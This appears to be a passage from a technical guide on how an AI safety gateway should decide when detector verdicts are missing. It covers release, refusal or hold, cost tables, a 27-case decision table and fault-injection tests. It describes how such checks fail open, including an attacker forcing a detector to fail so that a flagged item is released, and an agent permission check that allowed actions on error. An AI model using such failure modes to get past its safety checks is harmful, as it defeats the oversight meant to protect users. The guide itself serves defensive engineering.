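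The US catalogue of security controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, also leaves most of the decision to operators. Control SC-24 requires a system to fail into a "known state" that the organisation has defined for each type of failure. SI-22 requires organisations to identify alternative sources of information for essential functions and use them when the main source is unavailable, even if they are less accurate. A backup detector fits this description. A stricter control requires systems to remain secure when a firewall or other boundary device fails, so an operator whose gateway counts as a boundary device has less freedom.

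Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* covers what to do after a failure, including alerting staff and telling them the next step, which may be to restart the system, shut down a process or do nothing. Cloudaware's *SC-24 Fail in Known State (H)* lists SC-24 among the controls for FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US programme that approves cloud services for government use. A provider at that level therefore has to define its failure states in advance, but SC-24 doesn't specify whether a missing safety verdict should lead to release, refusal or a hold.

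### How email handles a temporary failure

Email has long had a standard way to report a temporary failure. When one mail server offers a message to another, the receiving server replies with a code that starts with 2 if it accepts the message, 5 if it rejects the message permanently, or 4 if the sender should try again later. *Enhanced Mail System Status Codes* (Vaudreuil, 2003) uses class 4 for valid messages that a temporary condition has delayed or stopped.

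Mail servers send a temporary-failure reply when their own checks fail. Palisade's *SMTP error code · temporary failure (4xx)* lists a full disk, an unwritable queue and a content-filter problem among the reasons for the code 451 4.3.0. With this reply, the receiver doesn't have to deliver an unscreened message or discard a legitimate one. The sending server keeps the message and retries, usually for several days, then tells the sender if delivery has failed.

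The email standard, as quoted in Egressif's *SMTP Errors*, calls for the temporary failure code rather than the permanent one if the same request could succeed later without any change to the request, the sender or the receiver. By that test, a busy detector is a temporary failure, and text that exceeds a detector's limit is a permanent one.

A mail program can also use the first digit to decide whether to retry when it doesn't recognise the rest of the code. A gateway could group its own codes in the same way, so that a new error from a vendor counts as a missing verdict instead of a pass.

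Temporary failures suit chatbots less well than email, which can wait for hours. A person using a chatbot usually can't wait that long, and chat programs may not resend a failed message automatically. Temporary failures suit agents better, because an agent can queue an email or payment and continue with other work. Each held item needs an expiry time, after which the gateway should refuse it and explain that no check took place.

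### A chat reply, a payment and a tone check

The right action for the same missing verdict can vary. In this comparison, refusing a harmless item counts as a loss of 1, holding an item always leads to the right decision, and 1% of items are harmful. For the tone check, "harmful" means rude.

| Item | Cost of a wrong release | Cost of a hold | Release below | Refuse above | Two passes, one missing | No verdicts |
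|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 50 | 0.6, because the user is waiting | 1.2% | 40% | Release | Release, by a small margin |
| Payment by an agent | 5,000 | 0.1, because the agent can do other work | 0.002% | 90% | Hold | Hold |
| Tone check | 0.2 | 0.3 | 83% | 83% | Release | Release |

The payment needs a pass from all three detectors. The gateway never holds for the tone check, because the loss from a release is at most 0.2 and the loss from a hold is always higher. The decision is least certain for the chat reply. If holds were slightly quicker or the share of harmful traffic somewhat higher, the decision for items with no verdicts would change, so an operator might reasonably hold those items anyway.

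Bhavsar similarly recommends that safety-critical checks fail closed and tone checks fail open. But in the guide's table of failures, Bhavsar also recommends failing open whenever a check takes longer than 200 milliseconds. A safety check that times out at that limit fits two rows with opposite instructions. An operator can prevent such conflicts by setting one result for each combination of verdicts.

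### How to verify the rule

This table gives the decision for each of the 27 combinations of flag, pass and missing. It uses the original costs of 50, 1 and 0.3, treats missing verdicts as uninformative and adds a quorum of two for release:

| A | B | C flags | C passes | C missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Refuse | Hold | Refuse |
| Flag | Pass | Hold | Release | Hold |
| Flag | Missing | Refuse | Hold | Hold |
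| Pass | Flag | Hold | Release | Hold |
| Pass | Pass | Release | Release | Release |
| Pass | Missing | Hold | Release | Hold (quorum) |
| Missing | Flag | Refuse | Hold | Hold |
| Missing | Pass | Hold | Release | Hold (quorum) |
| Missing | Missing | Hold | Hold (quorum) | Hold |

Without the quorum, the gateway would release an item with one pass and two missing verdicts, because the item's probability of harm is at most 0.2%. If A flagged an item, B passed it and C's verdict was missing, the gateway would hold the item. But an attacker could get it released by making A fail too, since only B's pass would remain.

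The `find_unsafe_silences` test finds six such cases without the quorum and none with it. If detectors fail independently, the quorum adds at most about 50 holds per 100,000 requests.

The written table describes what the gateway should do, and fault injection shows what it actually does. The operator replaces each detector in turn with a test program that fails on command, then compares the result with the table. With three detectors and the eight causes of missing verdicts listed earlier, there are 24 single-fault tests. Tests that cut off a shared network or account check how the gateway handles several failures at once. MITRE's list of weaknesses suggests specific faults:

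| Fault to inject | Weakness it can expose | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| An empty reply | Unchecked return value | The gateway fills in a pass |
| A new severity label | Missing default case | No rule applies, and the item continues |
| An error in the middle of a check | Detection of an error without action | The gateway logs the error and releases the item |
| An expired login | Improper handling of insufficient permissions | The gateway skips the detector |
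| Failure of all three detectors | Division by zero | The gateway crashes when it averages zero verdicts |

Each test should check the decision, the message to the user and the recorded cause. For an agent, the test should also check that no action ran before the decision.

A test can pass and still be checking for the wrong result. timetobuildbob's *Fail-Closed* describes a permission check in gptme, an AI agent program, that allowed actions when the check failed. One test, with "exception_auto_allows" in its name, checked for this behaviour. The developers changed the behaviour and renamed the test to end in "exception_denies". gptme still allows every action if nobody has configured a permission server, so operators of similar software should also test what happens when the configuration is missing.

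UpGuard's *SC-24* advises customers to ask vendors which failures they simulated, what happened and how the result differed from the expected state. It treats a lack of such tests in the past 12 months as a warning sign. An operator should also repeat these tests after changing a detector, a timeout or the gateway's software.

In live use, the operator should report the share of traffic released with no verdicts (unscreened) and, separately, the share released with only some. Files that no detector can read also count as unscreened. Under the 27-case table, about 4.2% of requests in the running example are released with two verdicts and none with fewer, so any release with one verdict or none would mean the gateway has a fault.

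The report should include the worst hour as well as the monthly average, because an hour in which a gateway releases everything unscreened is only about 0.14% of a month's traffic and barely changes the average. It should also count the requests refused or held because verdicts were missing, since these refusals and delays affect harmless users.
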